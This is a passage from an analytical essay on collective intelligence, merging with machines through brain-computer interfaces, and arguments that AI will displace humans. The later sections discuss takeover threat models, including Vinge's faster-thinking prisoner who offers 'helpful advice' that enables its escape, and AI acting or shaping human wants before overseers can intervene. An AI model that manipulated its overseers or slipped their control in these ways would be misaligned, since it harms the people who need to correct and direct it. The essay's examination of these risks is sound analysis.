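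Licklider and Taylor had just attended a project review that Engelbart ran in this way. The participants sat around six television monitors, and anyone could move a pointer that everyone saw. Speakers called up their working files when someone asked for details. The project was too big for anyone present, including the host, to know all of it. Licklider and Taylor estimated that the group did a week's work in two days. They also argued for doing the same over long distances. Only a few people can contribute much to any hard problem, and one organisation rarely has enough top jobs to keep them all happy. If they work apart, they may take a year to communicate what they could in a week together.

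Licklider and Taylor wanted to connect the half-dozen existing communities of computer users into a "supercommunity". Each member would have an OLIVER, a program that takes notes, keeps track of whom its owner respects, and handles minor matters for its owner. Today's AI assistants are getting close to this. They thought the effect on society would depend on whether being online was "a privilege or a right", since a network for a favoured few would widen the gap in intellectual opportunity. Licklider and Taylor never suggested that the network itself would think.

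Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, does suggest something like this. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, relies on stigmergy, which means that individuals work together without intending to, because each one changes surroundings that the others then respond to. Ants do this when they strengthen a scent trail by walking along it. On the web, stigmergy can work in two ways:

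- People leave traces of what they found useful, and the web gets better at answering the next person's query.
- People come across each other's unfinished work and add to it, which produces knowledge that nobody had planned.

Heylighen sees direct counterparts of both processes in the brain and expects the web to become a super-intelligent "global brain" for humanity. He estimates that the speed of sending information grew about 100 billion times in 200 years, from 0.03 bits per second for a letter on horseback. He also extrapolated the acceleration of innovation to a singularity around 2040. But we can infer little from the speed of the links about what people do with the messages, and ants also strengthen useful paths, so the likeness to a brain shows at most that the web can learn. Heylighen himself calls the global brain a metaphor in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, his history of the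 idea.

Wells wanted a world brain that would take charge. In the later version of the metaphor, people supply much of the thinking, but nobody makes decisions for the whole. P2P Foundation's *Global Brain* quotes a definition from a project on cybernetic philosophy: "No person, organization or computer is in control of this system".

### Vinge's projects and scenarios

Vinge turned these ideas into projects for computer science departments. One was to use local networks to build teams that achieve more than their members could alone, and to treat the group's activity as a "combination organism". He compared this to inventing a new set of rules of order. Software might keep a team focused on its subject better than a chairman can, and separate experts' knowledge from their egos. He limited the proposal to teams with a common task, warning that in a political meeting the same automation would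 simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

Vinge also wanted researchers to treat the whole internet as a combined human and machine tool. This proposal was moving faster than his others, and he thought it might lead to the Singularity first. His evidence was USENET, a worldwide collection of public discussion groups where the people who maintained computers could swap advice. He believed the systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity without this "group mind". He saw the network's anarchic growth as a sign of its potential. But he knew the idea could frighten people, and cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers* for the view that an internet waking up along with all humankind would be a nightmare.

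In 2008 Vinge turned his four possibilities into five scenarios by splitting the one about networks in two. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his descriptions. In the Internet Scenario, humanity with its networks, computers and databases becomes "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". In the Digital Gaia Scenario, the network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects becomes effective enough to be considered one, and the description does not include people.

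IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) reports that Vinge thought the Internet Scenario would leave the most room for argument about whether the Singularity had happened, since there might be no explicit sign of a superhuman player. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because the everyday world would feel so strange. His standard had also changed since 1993, when the network was supposed to "wake up"; by 2008 it only had to be effective enough.

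Writers on the larger mind often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- **Networks make individuals more capable.** To test this, researchers can give people the same problems with and without the network.
- **Groups on networks solve problems that no member could solve.** The fair comparison is with the best member working alone, with the same tools and as much time as that person needs.
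- **The network is itself a mind.** Someone would have to find thoughts or experiences that belong to the whole and to none of the people or programs in it, and would need a way of recognising them.

Search engines are some evidence that networks make individuals more capable, but very weak evidence that a network has a mind.

### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

A person can answer more questions with a network than without one, but philosophers disagree about how to describe the gain. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, set out the usual view that a calculator gives its user the right answer without improving the user's mathematical ability, because it does the reasoning for them. They count such help as intellectual augmentation but reserve "enhancement" for changes in how the person functions. They also mention the extended mind thesis as a challenge to this distinction.

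Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the thesis in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They began with the computer game Tetris, in which players must judge whether a falling shape will fit into a gap. Players take about a second to imagine a shape turned by 90 degrees, but about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button, so they often turn it on the screen to find out where it fits. Clark and Chalmers argued that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside.

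Their main example concerns two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They named four features that make the notebook count:

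1. Otto uses it constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it when it might help.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He trusts what he finds there automatically.
4. The information is there because he consciously accepted it at some time in the past.

They were unsure whether the fourth was necessary, since people can pick up beliefs without noticing.

The best-known objection, from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that being connected to a mind is different from being part of one. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil must think that 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician is holding it. They also argue that the words in a notebook, unlike thoughts, mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean.

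Clark replied that one could make the same joke about a brain cell. A single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't see a spiral, but it can still be part of what enables the monkey to see one. So the question is whether the notebook plays the right role in the whole system, not whether it thinks by itself. This answers the joke, but the two sides still disagree about which roles are the right ones. Much of this seems to be a dispute about where to draw the boundary of the mind, since Otto would reach the museum just as easily if Adams and Aizawa were right.

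Clark applied the thesis to generative AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He thinks many fears about the technology come from picturing the mind as confined to the brain, when humans have always built thinking systems out of whatever was around them. He gives the example of the board game Go, in which human players began to make more original moves after programs surpassed them. He also says people need to learn when an AI system deserves their trust, which he treats as a kind of cognitive hygiene.

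The advice is sensible, but it fits poorly with the example of Otto's notebook. Otto believes his notes without checking them, while a careful chatbot user checks much of its output. A chatbot also composes new answers, which its user has usually not accepted before. The company that runs it can change how it behaves overnight. Under the 1998 conditions, an AI system would therefore most clearly be part of a user's mind if the user trusted it too much. A system that kept a person's own notes and plans would be a better candidate.

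Clark and Chalmers thought the internet as a whole would usually fail their conditions for being part of a person's mind, though some files on the person's computer might pass. They also allowed that one person's beliefs could lie partly in another person, as in a couple who depend on each other's memories. But even if a document belonged to a thousand people's minds, those minds would only overlap, not merge into one thinker.

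### Groups that achieve more than their members

A group can achieve some things that no member could achieve alone. In December 2009 the American defence research agency DARPA moored ten red balloons across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology promised $2,000 to the first person to report each balloon, $1,000 to whoever had recruited that person, $500 to the recruiter's recruiter, and so on. About 4,400 people joined. Each of them only had to look around or pass on a message, and together they found all ten balloons in less than nine hours.

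Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins, required much more thought. In 2011 Firas Khatib and colleagues reported that players had modeled an enzyme from a monkey virus accurately enough for scientists to determine its structure. The players took three weeks, after specialists had tried for more than ten years. Members of one team improved on each other's models. The result is impressive, but nobody tested whether the best player could have done the same alone with unlimited time, so we don't know whether the group was necessary.

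Psychologists have tried to measure the ability of groups more systematically. Anita Woolley and colleagues, in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), asked whether groups have something like an individual's general intelligence, so that those that do well at one task tend to do well at others. They tested 699 people, first in 40 groups of three and then in 152 groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. In the 40 groups, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in performance.

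Surprisingly, the members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.15 with the group factor, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes had a correlation of 0.26, and groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower. Both correlations are low, and with fewer than 200 groups the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The result nevertheless became famous as evidence that a group's intelligence has little to do with how clever its members are.

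Later studies disagreed with each other. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that taking turns to speak had no benefit. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and argued that the support for a general factor was weak. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) then pooled 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a robust factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. They had much more data than the critics, but Woolley was among the researchers, so an equally large independent study would help.

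Even if Riedl and colleagues are right, the factor shows only that some groups are reliably better than others, not that a group can do what no member can. A group could score highly and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone.

A group's advantage also depends on its members knowing or trying different things. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students to estimate facts such as the number of crimes in Switzerland, and let some of them see the others' answers. Those students' estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students grew more confident. Connecting the members of a group too closely can therefore make the group worse. If millions of people now ask the same few AI systems for ideas, something similar could happen to them.

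The evidence so far is mixed. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) re-examined experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT, and found that ChatGPT users' ideas were less varied as a set. When the task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, nine ChatGPT users independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in an experiment with more than 800 people from over 40 countries. Participants saw ideas from earlier participants, an AI system or both, and their own ideas became examples for later participants. When many of the examples came from AI, the collection of ideas grew more varied, although the individual ideas were no more creative. The two results may be compatible, because people in the brainstorming experiments went separately to the same source, while Ashkinaze and colleagues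 added AI ideas to a pool that people were already sharing.

The largest study, by Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026), analysed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less. Successful scientists may be quicker to take up AI, so the tools may not have caused all of the gain. Most of the papers also date from before chatbots and used AI mainly to analyse data. The study still suggests that a tool can make each person in a network more capable while the network as a whole explores less, so evidence of individual gains doesn't show that the group has become more capable.

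### Why "waking up" has no agreed test

In 2007 the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, and Norvig said it had not, according to IEEE Spectrum. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Damien Broderick was sure that the world telephone network would never "wake up" at some critical density, however many switches it had. Neither man could test his claim, because nobody had worked out what to look for.

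Under Vinge's 2008 wording, a network only has to be effective, and that standard is too easy to meet. In 1900 the world's scientists, with their journals and libraries, were already discovering things that no individual could have discovered. By that standard, a superhuman being existed before computers did, and the internet has only made it faster.

If waking up means becoming conscious, researchers need a theory of consciousness, and they have several conflicting ones. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi have described, is one of the few that measures consciousness with a number. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it generates information as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. The sensor in a digital camera can take on an enormous number of states, but each of its million light detectors works independently,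 so the sensor as a whole scores zero. The human brain should score very high, because its parts are both specialised and closely connected.

One could in principle apply this measure to the internet. Tononi's simulations gave low scores to systems made of nearly independent modules, which counts against a network of separate computers and people. But he explained that researchers can calculate the measure only for very simple systems, because larger ones can be divided in so many ways. The theory is also in dispute. In 2025 a large collaboration published tests of it and a rival theory using brain recordings from 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of both.

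Koch and Tononi also proposed a practical test for consciousness, which was to show a machine a picture and ask it for a short description of what was going on. In 2008 no machine came close to passing. AI systems now describe pictures every day, but few researchers have concluded from this that the systems are conscious.

Behaviour is an even poorer guide for a network. We learn about other people's experiences largely by asking them. If a message online announced that the internet was awake, a person or a program would have written it, and we would have no reason to think that it came from the whole network. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a country takes in information, responds to threats, monitors itself and pursues goals, and that its citizens exchange huge amounts of information. If a suitable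 physical organisation is enough for consciousness, it is hard to say why a country should lack it. Some readers will conclude that the usual criteria for consciousness are too loose, and others that group minds are less absurd than they seem, but the argument does not provide a test for group consciousness.

People's place in the network does not depend on whether it forms a larger mind. Vinge (2010) hoped that humans and their networks together would let "something like humanity" guide further progress. But he also noticed that the number of people can never exceed a few billion, while the machines have much more room to grow. The USENET group that impressed him in 1993 consisted of people who used machines to reach each other. When AI agents write and answer many of the messages, the network may solve more problems than before while people contribute a shrinking share of the thinking.

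## The case for merging with machines through brain-computer interfaces

People contribute less to a network as machines do more of the work on it, partly because people have to read and type. Some technologists want to replace reading and typing with a direct connection between brain and machine. Developers design today's brain-computer interfaces mainly for patients, for example to let people with paralysis move a cursor. Advocates of merging want healthy people to use them too, with the eventual goal of person and machine thinking as one.

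Most of their reasoning fits a single argument:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence, and nobody can prevent it for long.
2. A superintelligence that is separate from people will leave them powerless or dead.
3. A superintelligence that is joined to people will carry their aims with it.
4. So people should join themselves to machines, and do it before a separate superintelligence gets too far ahead.

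Someone who thinks governments could hold AI back for a long time will reject the first step of the argument, and someone who thinks people can build a separate machine that reliably serves them will reject the second. The advocates rely on different steps, so an objection that defeats one advocate's case may not affect another's.

### Whether superintelligence is coming regardless

Sam Altman had been helping to run OpenAI for about two years when he wrote about merging with machines in *The Merge* (2017). He was certain that superhuman AI would come unless people destroyed themselves first. He reasoned that scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them, and added that computing power and the number of clever people working on AI were both growing exponentially.

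"Eventually" could be a long time. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no confirmed human clone. AI is surely harder to hold back than human cloning, which offers little profit or military advantage, but even a delay of a few decades would give people time to find alternatives to merging. Altman also now heads one of the companies trying to build superintelligence, so whether it arrives depends partly on him.

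Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, arrived at merging with machines by ruling out the alternatives. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he first considered letting a single international body build superintelligence and stop everyone else from doing so. He found that people don't trust anybody with that much power. In nine small Twitter polls, he asked whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead or have everyone wait ten years longer. The majority chose the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven of them.

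He then considered having many companies and people build many AIs that keep each other in check. He doubted that the balance would last, because keeping Ethereum balanced had taken constant effort. Among the programs that keep the network running, Prysm's share had fallen from above 70% to under 45% only because people worked to reduce it. An AI that can improve itself might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to correct the imbalance.

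This left Buterin with merging as the remaining option. He thought that without a world government strong enough to catch every small group experimenting on its own hardware, somebody would build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people. His polls count slightly against this conclusion, since they suggest that many people would welcome a delay, and Buterin wondered whether a ban on the most advanced research might be more popular than licensing rules. But the people who answer his Twitter polls are a poor sample of the public, and a popular ban could still fail.

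Other advocates spend less time arguing that superintelligence is coming. In his 85-slide deck *bci/acc*, McConaghy simply states that it is and goes straight on to how people should react. The newsletter *Hyperdimensional* is more tentative. Its writer finds it hard to imagine how people could keep their "collective grasp on the world" without several further breakthroughs, and believes a faster fusion of humans and machines will be one of them.

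### What people would lose to a separate machine

The advocates fear different things. Altman feared a conflict between humans and machines. He thought that if two species both want to be dominant, only one can succeed, so it would be better to have one team whose members all care about each other. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humans might be only "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) But the conflict follows only if the machines want to dominate, and Altman gave no reason why they would. Good, for example, hoped for a docile machine, which would not compete with anyone.

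Elon Musk is more worried that people will become useless. As Erler and Müller summarise his reasoning, progress in AI will eventually make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. This could happen without any machine attacking them, if humans were no longer the most capable thinkers. Musk has therefore talked about brain-computer interfaces that would ultimately produce "superhuman intelligence".

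Buterin cares more about who makes the decisions. Even if many superintelligent AIs settled into a stable balance, he wrote, people would be living in a universe "where humans are pets". An owner may care a great deal about a pet's welfare, but the pet doesn't decide where they live. Buterin therefore wouldn't be satisfied with kind treatment by machines, which is the main difference between him and people who would accept a benevolent superintelligence.

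The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made the idea of merging with machines famous, predicted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that at an event this September, Kurzweil described phones and other external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to AI, and said he wanted to merge the smartphone with the brain. In his view, people exist to push into new territory and "expand who we are".

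Kurzweil's case for merging does not depend on AI being dangerous, but it gives people who are content as they are no reason to merge. His predicted dates are also a problem for anyone who shares Altman's fear, because machines would be at least as intelligent as people for sixteen years before the merge happened.

### How joining would carry human aims along

Buterin gives the most detailed account of the third step, which begins with ordinary software. In 2023 the best-known AI picture tools took one instruction from the user and did the rest. Buterin preferred programs in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. If people take part at every stage, they have less reason to hand over the high-level planning to the AI, and it has less chance to do something that nobody wanted.

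He then asked what would happen to this arrangement as AI got faster. People using tools by hand could not compete with a machine that thinks a thousand times faster, so they would have to work more closely with machines. Brain-computer interfaces could shorten each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and would make it easier to ask for help. Biological improvements to the brain might come next, and eventually people might upload their minds to computers.

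Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, restates the case for merging as a plan in three stages. For now, developers would build AI as a tool rather than a highly autonomous agent. Later, they would tighten the feedback between people and AI with virtual reality, sensors that detect muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces. Finally, superintelligence would emerge from the close combination of people and AI.

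Critics who work on AI safety had told Buterin that AI might match people's general abilities in only three years and reach superintelligence three years after that. In that case, they said, speeding up helpful technology would not be enough, and somebody would also have to slow down the harmful kind. Buterin took this seriously enough to discuss which regulations he could support. One was to make users legally liable for what their AI does, which would give them a reason to direct it closely. He has called the result he wants "mecha suits for the human mind", after the robots that a pilot wears and steers from inside, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks*.

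Saturnin Pugnet focuses almost entirely on the third step in *Phase Lock* (2026), a manifesto published in October. He begins with "the bandwidth problem". AI is getting more capable, but people still steer it with keyboards, screens and clicks, so their ability to direct it falls behind. He distinguishes two ways to keep AI in line with human values. In "alignment-by-control", people constrain the machine from outside, which he thinks can work for the next few years. In "alignment-by-integration", they connect their values and intentions directly to the machine, and he believes only this will last. He calls the time left to choose the terms the "Phase Lock Window", and expects humans to have no say once it closes.

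Pugnet gives brain-computer interfaces three uses in this plan:

- The brain is a blueprint for an intelligence that is aligned with human values.
- Signals from the brain are training data, from which an AI could learn what people want directly, without inferring it from what they write and make.
- A wider connection lets more pass between mind and machine, and may eventually enlarge the mind itself.

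Only the third use is a case for merging, because the first two uses would not require it. Researchers could record brain activity from volunteers and train a separate AI on it to understand people better. If that worked very well, it would weaken the second step of the argument, because a separate superintelligence would then be less dangerous.

### Degrees of merging

"Merging" can mean almost anything from heavy phone use to life without a body. Altman included both electrodes in the brain and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". It helps to separate five degrees:

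1. A person uses a chatbot or a phone constantly, but nothing touches the brain.
2. An implant or headset reads from the brain, so the person can give commands by thinking. Answers still come through the eyes and ears.
3. An interface also writes, which means that it stimulates nerve cells and can change what the person perceives, feels or does.
4. Artificial parts gradually replace the brain's own, until little of the original is left.
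5. A computer runs a copy of the person's mind without the body, which advocates call uploading.

Brain-computer interfaces that read brain activity and those that stimulate the brain can serve the same purpose in very different ways. Erler and Müller compare a device that detects when its user is distracted and alerts them with one that stimulates the brain to improve the user's focus. A user of the first device still has to decide to pay attention after the alert.

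Researchers at MIT Media Lab hope that tiny electronic devices could eventually act as synthetic nerve cells, adding new nodes to the brain's networks. No part of the brain would have to be removed, but some of the thinking would take place in hardware. The group says it wants to preserve human agency.

Altman has been drawn to several of these degrees of merging. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* reports that he told a press dinner he would "definitely not sew something to my brain", but would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and that perhaps he wanted a read-only device. Yet Torres (2026), a critic of the merge, points out in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that Altman said in 2016 he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud.

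Altman wanted to avoid a conflict between humans and AI by merging the two species into one. A read-only device would be convenient, but it wouldn't achieve this, because a person who sends thoughts to ChatGPT and reads the replies is still separate from it. The same is true of a person who has a close friendship with a chatbot. Merging them literally would probably require the machine to at least write to the brain, and perhaps to take over some of its work.

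Kurzweil's wish for a phone inside the brain also requires writing to the brain, since a phone has to deliver information as well as receive it. Pugnet's training data require only reading from the brain, but his hope of widening the mind requires much more. Musk wants superhuman intelligence, which a better way of giving commands would not provide, and Erler and Müller observe that the details of how he would achieve it are far from clear.

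Buterin's argument requires the most radical change, although it starts with drawing programs. To keep pace with something a thousand times faster, people would need brains that think faster, as well as a quicker connection to the machine. Uploading is the clearest candidate among the stages he lists. People who like his first stage may not realise that his reasoning leads this far. Whether an uploaded person would still be the same person is a separate dispute.

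### The companies in 2026

Neuralink, which Musk co-founded, is the best-known company in the field. A robot places the company's implants in the brain, with electrodes close to the nerve cells. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains why the implant's position matters. To help a paralysed person move a cursor, the company puts the implant in the motor cortex, where attempts to move an arm or hand produce signals. To restore speech, the company would have to put it in a speech area. Placing electrodes deeper gives cleaner signals but risks damaging tissue, and scars can weaken the signals over time.

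These implants read signals from the brain. Neuralink is also working on Blindsight, an implant that would send signals into the brain by stimulating the visual cortex of people who have lost their sight, according to McGill in *2026 Annual Report*. Both kinds of implant are treatments for patients, and neither is close to the merged intelligence that Musk describes.

Merge Labs is named after the idea. In January it announced that it had raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. Altman is one of its six founders, in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The company says it wants interfaces that anyone can use, according to a statement reproduced in Live Forever Club's *Merge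 Labs*.

Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor and one of the company's founders, told Core Memory that the company wants to reach many more nerve cells than existing devices do, without pushing anything into brain tissue. Its first approach combines ultrasound with proteins. Ultrasound can pass deep into the brain and pick up signs of activity, but it misses detail that an electrode next to a cell would catch. The company hopes to introduce proteins that make the cells' activity easier for ultrasound to detect. Ultrasound might also alter brain activity, so the same method could one day send information into the brain as well as read it. The founders haven't said how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory supposes this would take gene therapy, and says no current therapy could spread widely enough.

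Alex Blania, another founder, said that if very capable AI is coming, people need a way to use it to become more imaginative and creative and to understand more. He considers a device that does this as important as human-level AI, because it would make AI meaningful to people. His reasoning has little to do with danger and is closer to Kurzweil's than to Altman's 2017 post.

Subsense, the company that Kurzweil joined in September as an adviser, aims to build a brain-computer interface that requires no surgery. Tetiana Aleksandrova and Artem Sokolov founded the company, and Subsense (2025) announced $17 million in initial funding, which has since grown to $27 million. Users would inhale nanoparticles through the nose, like an allergy spray. The Rundown AI's *Ray Kurzweil joins Subsense’s push for a brain interface* describes two kinds of nanoparticle. One would scatter near-infrared light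 differently when nearby nerve cells are active, so that a headset could read the change. The other would turn a magnetic field into small electrical effects that stimulate the cells. Subsense is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed at the September event was a non-working mock-up.

All three companies are starting with patients. Sumner Norman of Merge Labs says that restoring lost functions and adding new ones "live on a continuum". This is plausible for the hardware. But a patient who cannot move has much to gain from a modest device and good reason to accept its risks, while a healthy person can already use a keyboard. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported that some investors expect healthy people to want the technology anyway, or to feel they must get it to keep up.

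Pugnet expects control from outside to work for only the next few years. If he is right, it may fail before most people can get a brain-computer interface. Subsense hopes to offer a consumer interface from 2031 onward, and Blania expects that Merge Labs will probably need many years.

### Which side would set the aims

Even if the companies succeed and the connection is as fast as anyone could want, the third step doesn't follow. A connection only carries signals, and it would carry them just as well if the machine made all the decisions.

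If the machine thinks a thousand times faster than the person, which is Buterin's own figure, it could do nearly 17 hours' worth of human thinking in the minute the person takes to consider a plan. Shortening the exchange between them from seconds to milliseconds hardly helps, because the person spends that minute thinking, not typing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related objection that the connection is not the main thing holding people back. The joined system can wait for the person and lose most of its speed, or it can act before the person understands the plan.

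The person might not notice. OpenAI expects interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. When a signal is unclear, the software has to guess what the person meant, and if the result is a good plan, the person may well believe it was their own. An interface that writes to the brain could also change what the person wants. The person would then sincerely approve of whatever the system did, but their approval would no longer limit what it does.

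Altman described something similar, though not as an objection. He argued that the merge had already begun, citing as evidence that phones determine what people do, social media feeds how they feel, and search engines what they think. He admitted that he too found the algorithms very hard to resist. In these examples people are closely joined to machines, but companies set the aims by deciding what the software should maximise.

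Buterin sees part of this danger. He would like a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work, so that closed companies don't control devices that read and write people's minds. That might protect users from those companies, but it would do less to protect them from a machine with its own aims.

In *We're not in the merge*, Hudson (2017) replied that Altman's picture "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". If engineers know how to make the machine half of a merged mind defer to the human half, they could probably make a separate machine defer to people too, which would leave much less need to merge. If they don't know how, people who merge will have given a machine they cannot control access to their brains. Buterin and Pugnet can answer that deference will be easier to achieve when people take part in every decision and the AI learns directly from their brains.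 They may be right, but that is a claim about how to train an AI, and a faster connection would not prove it.

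## The case that humans will be displaced all the same

People who favor tools, networks or merging with machines all expect humans to keep doing some of the thinking. Others expect machines to take over both the thinking and the decisions, whichever route people choose. Most of them think people will hand over the work themselves, usually for good reasons at the time, so their case does not assume that the machines will be hostile.

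### From Butler to Vinge

People feared being displaced by machines long before the computer. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed most of its advanced machines in a revolution started by a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". The treatise expresses no fear of any existing machine, but alarm at how quickly machines are changing compared with human bodies. It answers the objection that machines exist only to serve by arguing that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". It claims that people already depend on machines so much that almost everyone would be dead within six weeks without them. It also points out that people keep improving machines because anyone who refuses will fall behind competitors, and it predicts that most people will accept the result as long as it brings them better food and clothing.

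Butler also gave the opposing view. A second Erewhonian writer argued that machines are extra limbs, so a man digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm. Rich people, he said, had more of these limbs than the poor because they could hire a special train. This is close to Engelbart's idea, ninety years later, of the person as part of a larger system. Butler had already tried out the two views in separate newspaper articles, and in the novel the first writer wins the argument.

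The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* for a BBC radio discussion programme. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way described in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a more specific reason in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A machine may work so much faster than the people in charge of it that they find out what it is doing too late to stop it, like a driver who sees a wall too late to brake.

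Vinge's remark that a superhuman machine would be no more a tool than humans are the tools of rabbits belongs to the same tradition. Vinge also described a case in which the weaker side tries to keep control. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the masters. While a master takes one minute to answer a question, the prisoner has the equivalent of nearly two years to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that happened to make escape possible.

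### What it costs to wait for a person

Unlike a prisoner, a machine might not want to get out. But even if it is perfectly obedient, the difference in speed also gives people a reason to remove other people from the work.

Suppose that people do a fraction *h* of a task, measured by how long the task used to take, and that machines do the rest *k* times faster than before. The whole task then goes faster by a factor of

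1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

Suppose a project used to take 1,000 hours. People still do a tenth of it, so *h* is 0.1, and machines do the rest a thousand times faster. The people need 100 hours and the machines need 0.9, so the project takes 100.9 hours, which is about 9.9 times faster. Better machines would barely help, because even infinitely fast ones would make the project only 10 times faster. But if the machines also did the people's tenth at their own speed, the project would take one hour, so removing the people would make it about a hundred times faster again.

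Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component will speed up a whole system. The 15 per cent of his time that Licklider spent thinking set the same kind of limit on how much a computer could help him. Nobody could remove that limit in 1960, because no machine could do the thinking.

The example assumes that a machine can now do the people's part as well as they do. It also assumes that the machines sit idle while the people work. If the machines can start on other projects in the meantime, the delay matters less, and the main drawback of keeping people is paying for 100 hours of their time. Finally, it assumes that finishing sooner is worth a lot, but a company that designs a bridge in an hour still has to wait for the steel before building it.

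The result also depends heavily on how much of the work people do. If they cut their part from 100 hours to one, by reviewing the work instead of sharing in it, the project takes about two hours. Removing them would then only double the speed, and many companies might keep them if their review caught serious mistakes. So the argument is much weaker when people do a thousandth of the work than when they do a tenth. But it is hard to direct a thousand-hour project properly in one hour.

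The machine does not have to be very reliable to finish sooner than people. If one attempt in fifty succeeds and each takes an hour, it will need fifty hours on average, about half as long as people would. This works only if someone can quickly tell a good result from a bad one. A computer can check a formal proof, so failed attempts do almost no harm. With a new law or a company merger, it may take years to find out that the plan was bad, and the harm from a single failure could outweigh all the time saved.

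### Why refusing might not help

Vinge thought humans would eventually be displaced even if a company or a country chose to keep people in the work and accepted the disadvantage. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was deadly afraid of it. He applied the same argument to building rules of conduct into a machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the unrestricted one.

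Butler had satirized this problem in Erewhon. The Erewhonians argued for several years about which inventions to destroy, and settled on everything invented in the previous 271 years, a period just long enough to include a kind of mangle that washerwomen used. The civil war that followed reportedly halved the population. The opponents of machinery won it by using every known improvement in weapons and inventing several new ones.

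Vinge's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. A restriction gives rivals an advantage only if it does not apply to them. Airlines can obey limits on pilots' working hours without ruining themselves because their competitors have to obey them too. But the more a rule hinders those who follow it, the more they gain by breaking it, and a rule that made every project a hundred times slower would create an exceptionally strong incentive to cheat. Rules are also much harder to enforce between countries than within one. Vinge himself left some room for choice, comparing people to someone who starts an avalanche and may at least be able to choose where to give it a push.

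### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how competition could remove people from a whole society. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. One is that people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that they cannot function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.

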